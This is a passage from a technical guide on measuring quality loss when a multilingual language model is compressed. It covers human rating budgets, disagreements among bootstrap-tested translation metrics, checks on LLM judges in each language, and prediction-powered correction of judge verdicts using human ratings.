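Rating more pairs is usually better than having several people rate each one. If each rater picks the better answer 80% of the time, detecting a true win rate of 42% takes about 850 pairs with one rater each. With a majority vote of three raters, it takes about 490 pairs but 1,470 ratings. The team still needs two people to rate some of the pairs to measure how often raters agree.

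If people score answers instead of choosing between them, both versions of the model should answer the same prompts. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used human ratings from six sets of WMT translations and found that giving the two systems different texts raised the variance of the estimated difference by 16% to 181%.

### Run several metrics and look into conflicts

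For translation or summaries, adding metrics requires only more computing time. Results can depend heavily on which metric is used, as the WMT26 compression competition shows. In *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank*, Gowda compressed Gemma 3 12B for translation from Czech to German, English to Chinese and English to Egyptian Arabic, then scored the results with several metrics on 1,121 text segments.

Gowda used a paired bootstrap to see which differences could be chance. For each segment, a program subtracted one version's score from the other's. It then drew 1,121 of these differences at random, with repeats allowed, and recorded which version had the better average. Gowda repeated the draw and comparison 4,000 times. The table shows how often the uncompressed model had the better average, so 50% means no visible difference.

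| | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | NF4, another 4-bit format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 71% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| chrF | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 55% | 98% | 56% | 99% |
| COMET | 61% | 59% | 89% | 48% |
| XCOMET | 13% | 35% | 53% | 10% |
| BLEURT | 13% | 60% | 40% | 5% |

All of these metrics except chrF are neural networks trained to assess translations. MetricX-24 showed a loss in every 4-bit copy, while BLEURT scored the NF4 copy above the original in 95% of the draws. A developer who ran only COMET would have seen no clear loss anywhere.

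Gowda settled the conflict using WMT's 2024 comparison of metrics with professional ratings, in which MetricX-24 was in the top group, CometKiwi-XXL ranked above older metrics and chrF ranked much lower. He therefore relied mainly on MetricX-24, with CometKiwi-XXL as a check, and concluded that 8-bit compression caused no detectable loss and 4-bit compression a small one. On MetricX-24, where lower is better, the original model scored 5.49, the copy with 8-bit weights 5.52 and the copy with 4-bit weights 5.72.

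The metrics differed greatly in sensitivity. Gowda estimated how many segments each metric would need for a 95% interval to exclude zero, given the difference it had measured for the 4-bit weights. The estimates were 172 for MetricX-24, 989 for CometKiwi-XXL and about 85,000 for COMET. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly twice as many.

The bootstrap can only show that a difference in scores would probably recur on similar texts, not that readers would notice it, and Gowda had no human ratings of his own translations. BLEURT scored a 32-bit copy higher than the 16-bit original in 97% of the draws, although the two should be practically identical. With 60 comparisons in the full results, a few such cases would arise by chance. The published percentages pool the three language pairs, so they don't show whether the 4-bit loss was in German, Chinese or Arabic.

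When metrics conflict, someone who knows the language should read the segments where they differ most. If only chrF falls, the cause may be harmless rewording, but it can also be an answer in the wrong dialect. For this reason, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* advises researchers who have reference texts to keep running chrF alongside an LLM judge. Software can also cause false alarms. By checking his program against another, Gowda discovered that his had left out one of the model's settings and slightly lowered the model's quality.

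A compressed model that has been trained further to restore its quality needs testing on text unlike that training data. When Gowda trained a 4-bit copy further on news translations, its MetricX-24 score (lower is better) improved from 4.28 to 4.12 on similar texts but worsened from 5.84 to 7.23 on the competition's texts.

### Check the judge in every language

Open-ended answers usually have no reference text, so the team will probably want an LLM judge. The same survey ends with a checklist for researchers who use one. Its main questions, adapted to this case, are:

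- Which languages will the judge assess, and how well resourced is each?
- In which of them has someone compared its verdicts with human ratings?
- Is there a confidence interval for each language?
- Did more than one judge model assess the answers?
- Would a metric that doesn't use an LLM work as well?
- Who were the human raters, how well do they know the language, and what happened when they disagreed?

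The checklist identifies judges that nobody has tested in Telugu, but it sets no pass mark. It also doesn't cover whether the judge is equally accurate on the original model and the compressed copy, so the team should have people rate answers from both. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy. If people find 20 bad answers among 200 and the judge flags 12 of them, its detection rate is 60%, give or take 21 points.

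A quicker supplement is to add known errors to good answers, as Chang and colleagues did, for example by removing Japanese honorifics. A native speaker could prepare a hundred examples in a day or two. But invented errors may be easier to spot than the errors that compression causes.

The judge's instructions also need testing in each language. Mehrabi and colleagues ranked prompting strategies for each judge by the scores they produced. On translation, the average correlation between two judges' rankings was 0.46 in high-resource languages but only 0.04 in low-resource ones, so in low-resource languages a prompt's rank with one judge does not predict its rank with another.

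LLM judges can agree well with people even in low-resource languages. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score from three LLM judges correlated at about 0.8 with the average from three people on 100 items in low-resource languages, no worse than in high-resource ones. On a five-point scale, the LLM judges scored as generously as the people in low-resource languages and about 0.3 points lower in the others. These results are encouraging, but averaging three people's scores removes much of the noise that a single rater would add.

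### Judges trained for the task

Developers have also trained open models as multilingual judges. These cost little to run and, unlike a commercial service, don't change between tests. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* summarizes results for Hercule, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to judge answers in six languages, including Telugu. Trained judges usually did better than much larger models not trained for judging, and a separate judge for each language did better than one trained on all six. When Hercule was given a reference answer, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.42 to 0.78, depending on the language. Part of the evidence is agreement with GPT-4o's scores, so copying GPT-4o's mistakes would also improve a judge's results.

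The newer mR3 and DIBJudge both picked the better answer more than 85% of the time on MM-Eval. M-Prometheus, from 2025, is another multilingual judge, but Mehrabi and colleagues note that its developers kept the prompting method fixed, so it is unclear how much its verdicts depend on that method. None of the results for Hercule, mR3 or DIBJudge comes from comparing a model with its compressed copy, where the differences are smaller. A trained judge is a sensible option for a team that can't afford a large commercial model, but it has to pass the same checks in Japanese, Telugu and Arabic.

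### Correct many judge verdicts with a few human ratings

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's verdicts on many items with human ratings of a random few:

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on the rated items

Suppose a judge compares 2,000 pairs of Japanese answers and gives the compressed model a win rate of 47%. People rate 200 of those pairs, chosen at random, and give it 41%. This is 5 points lower than the judge's 46% on the same 200 pairs, so the corrected win rate is 47 − 5 = 42%.

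The correction works because the human average on all 2,000 pairs equals the judge's average plus the average difference between them. The team knows the judge's average, and a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the difference. If the judge favours the compressed model by five points, the bias adds five points to the judge's average and subtracts five from the difference, so it cancels out whatever its cause.

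A refined version gives the judge less weight when it is a poor guide:

estimate = human average on rated items + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on rated items)

With λ = 1 this is the same as the simple version, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge. If the judge and the raters agree on 80% of pairs, the best weight in the example is about 0.6.

| | Win rate | 95% interval |
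|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 47% | ± 2.2 points |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 41% | ± 6.8 points |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 42% | ± 6.2 points |
| Combined, λ = 0.6 | 41.6% | ± 5.6 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval would exclude the right answer if human ratings of all 2,000 pairs gave a win rate of 42%. Gao and colleagues found the same problem in real translation data. Intervals based only on an LLM judge's scores contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that combined the judge's scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

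How much the judge saves depends on its correlation with the raters, ρ. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the saving as an effective number of human ratings, where n is the number of rated items and N the total:

effective ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

When both win rates are near 50%, ρ is twice the rate of agreement minus one. For 200 ratings and 2,000 judged pairs, the formula gives:

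| Judge agrees with raters on | ρ² | Effective ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of pairs | 0.64 | 472 |
| 80% of pairs | 0.36 | 296 |
| 70% of pairs | 0.16 | 234 |
| 60% of pairs | 0.04 | 207 |

When the judge agrees with human raters on 80% of pairs, 200 human ratings plus its verdicts on 2,000 pairs are as informative as 296 human ratings alone, close to the 306 needed to detect a 42% win rate. Having it judge 20,000 pairs raises that equivalent only to 311. At 60% agreement, the judge adds almost nothing. Arawjo recommends aiming for a squared correlation (ρ²) of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge if it is below 0.2, which here means less than about 72% agreement. In the PARIKSHA study of Indian languages, GPT-4 agreed with raters on 69% of pairs, so using it as the judge might not have reduced the number of human ratings needed by much.

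To estimate how many human ratings a judge can save, a team that works with scores has to use the correlation between the human and judge score differences, as Gao and colleagues point out. A judge's scores can have a correlation of 0.8 with human scores across all answers because both are lower on harder prompts. If the correlation on the difference between the two versions is 0.3, the judge saves about 9% of the human ratings, not the 64% that a correlation of 0.8 would imply.

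The correction is needed even when a judge's scores agree well with human scores. In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses simulated data, a new prompt made a system's answers better but shorter, and the judge favoured longer answers. The judge's scores showed almost no difference between the two versions (−0.08 points out of 25), even though their agreement with human scores was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After correction with 15 rated items per version, the new prompt scored 1.43 points higher.

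For this method, Arawjo advises at least 30 rated items for each version, the same items for both, and separate data for adjusting the judge's prompt. He also found ordinary bootstrap intervals too narrow with fewer than 100 items. Sending people only the pairs that look interesting would break the random sampling the correction relies on. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version for ranking several models, in which earlier results determine which models people compare next. Each language also needs its own ratings, because a correction based on Japanese answers doesn't measure the judge's errors in Telugu.

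### What to do first when money is short

A team with little money should start with the question-by-question comparison on tests it already has. It can also count empty answers, endless repetition and replies in the wrong language, and score them as zero. These checks cost almost nothing and may let the team reject a badly damaged copy before paying for ratings.

The next step is to write the prompts, because every later measurement depends on them. One native speaker per language can write a few dozen, then read both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. If a fault affects 5% of the compressed model's answers, someone who reads 50 of them has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. This can't measure a small loss, but it can reveal a kind of fault that no metric was designed to detect.

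The team should set its margin and buy human ratings before it spends money on building a judge. The ratings are useful by themselves, and they also show whether a judge would be good enough to add. If ρ² turns out to be 0.1, the team will have avoided paying for one that isn't.

Spreading a small budget evenly may be a mistake. If a team splits 300 ratings equally among three languages, it can reliably detect only a win rate of 36% or lower in each. With all 300 in one language, it can detect a win rate of about 42%. It makes sense to concentrate on the language where the earlier checks raised the most doubt. In the other two, the team can release an 8-bit copy, which usually loses much less quality, until it can afford to test the smaller copy.
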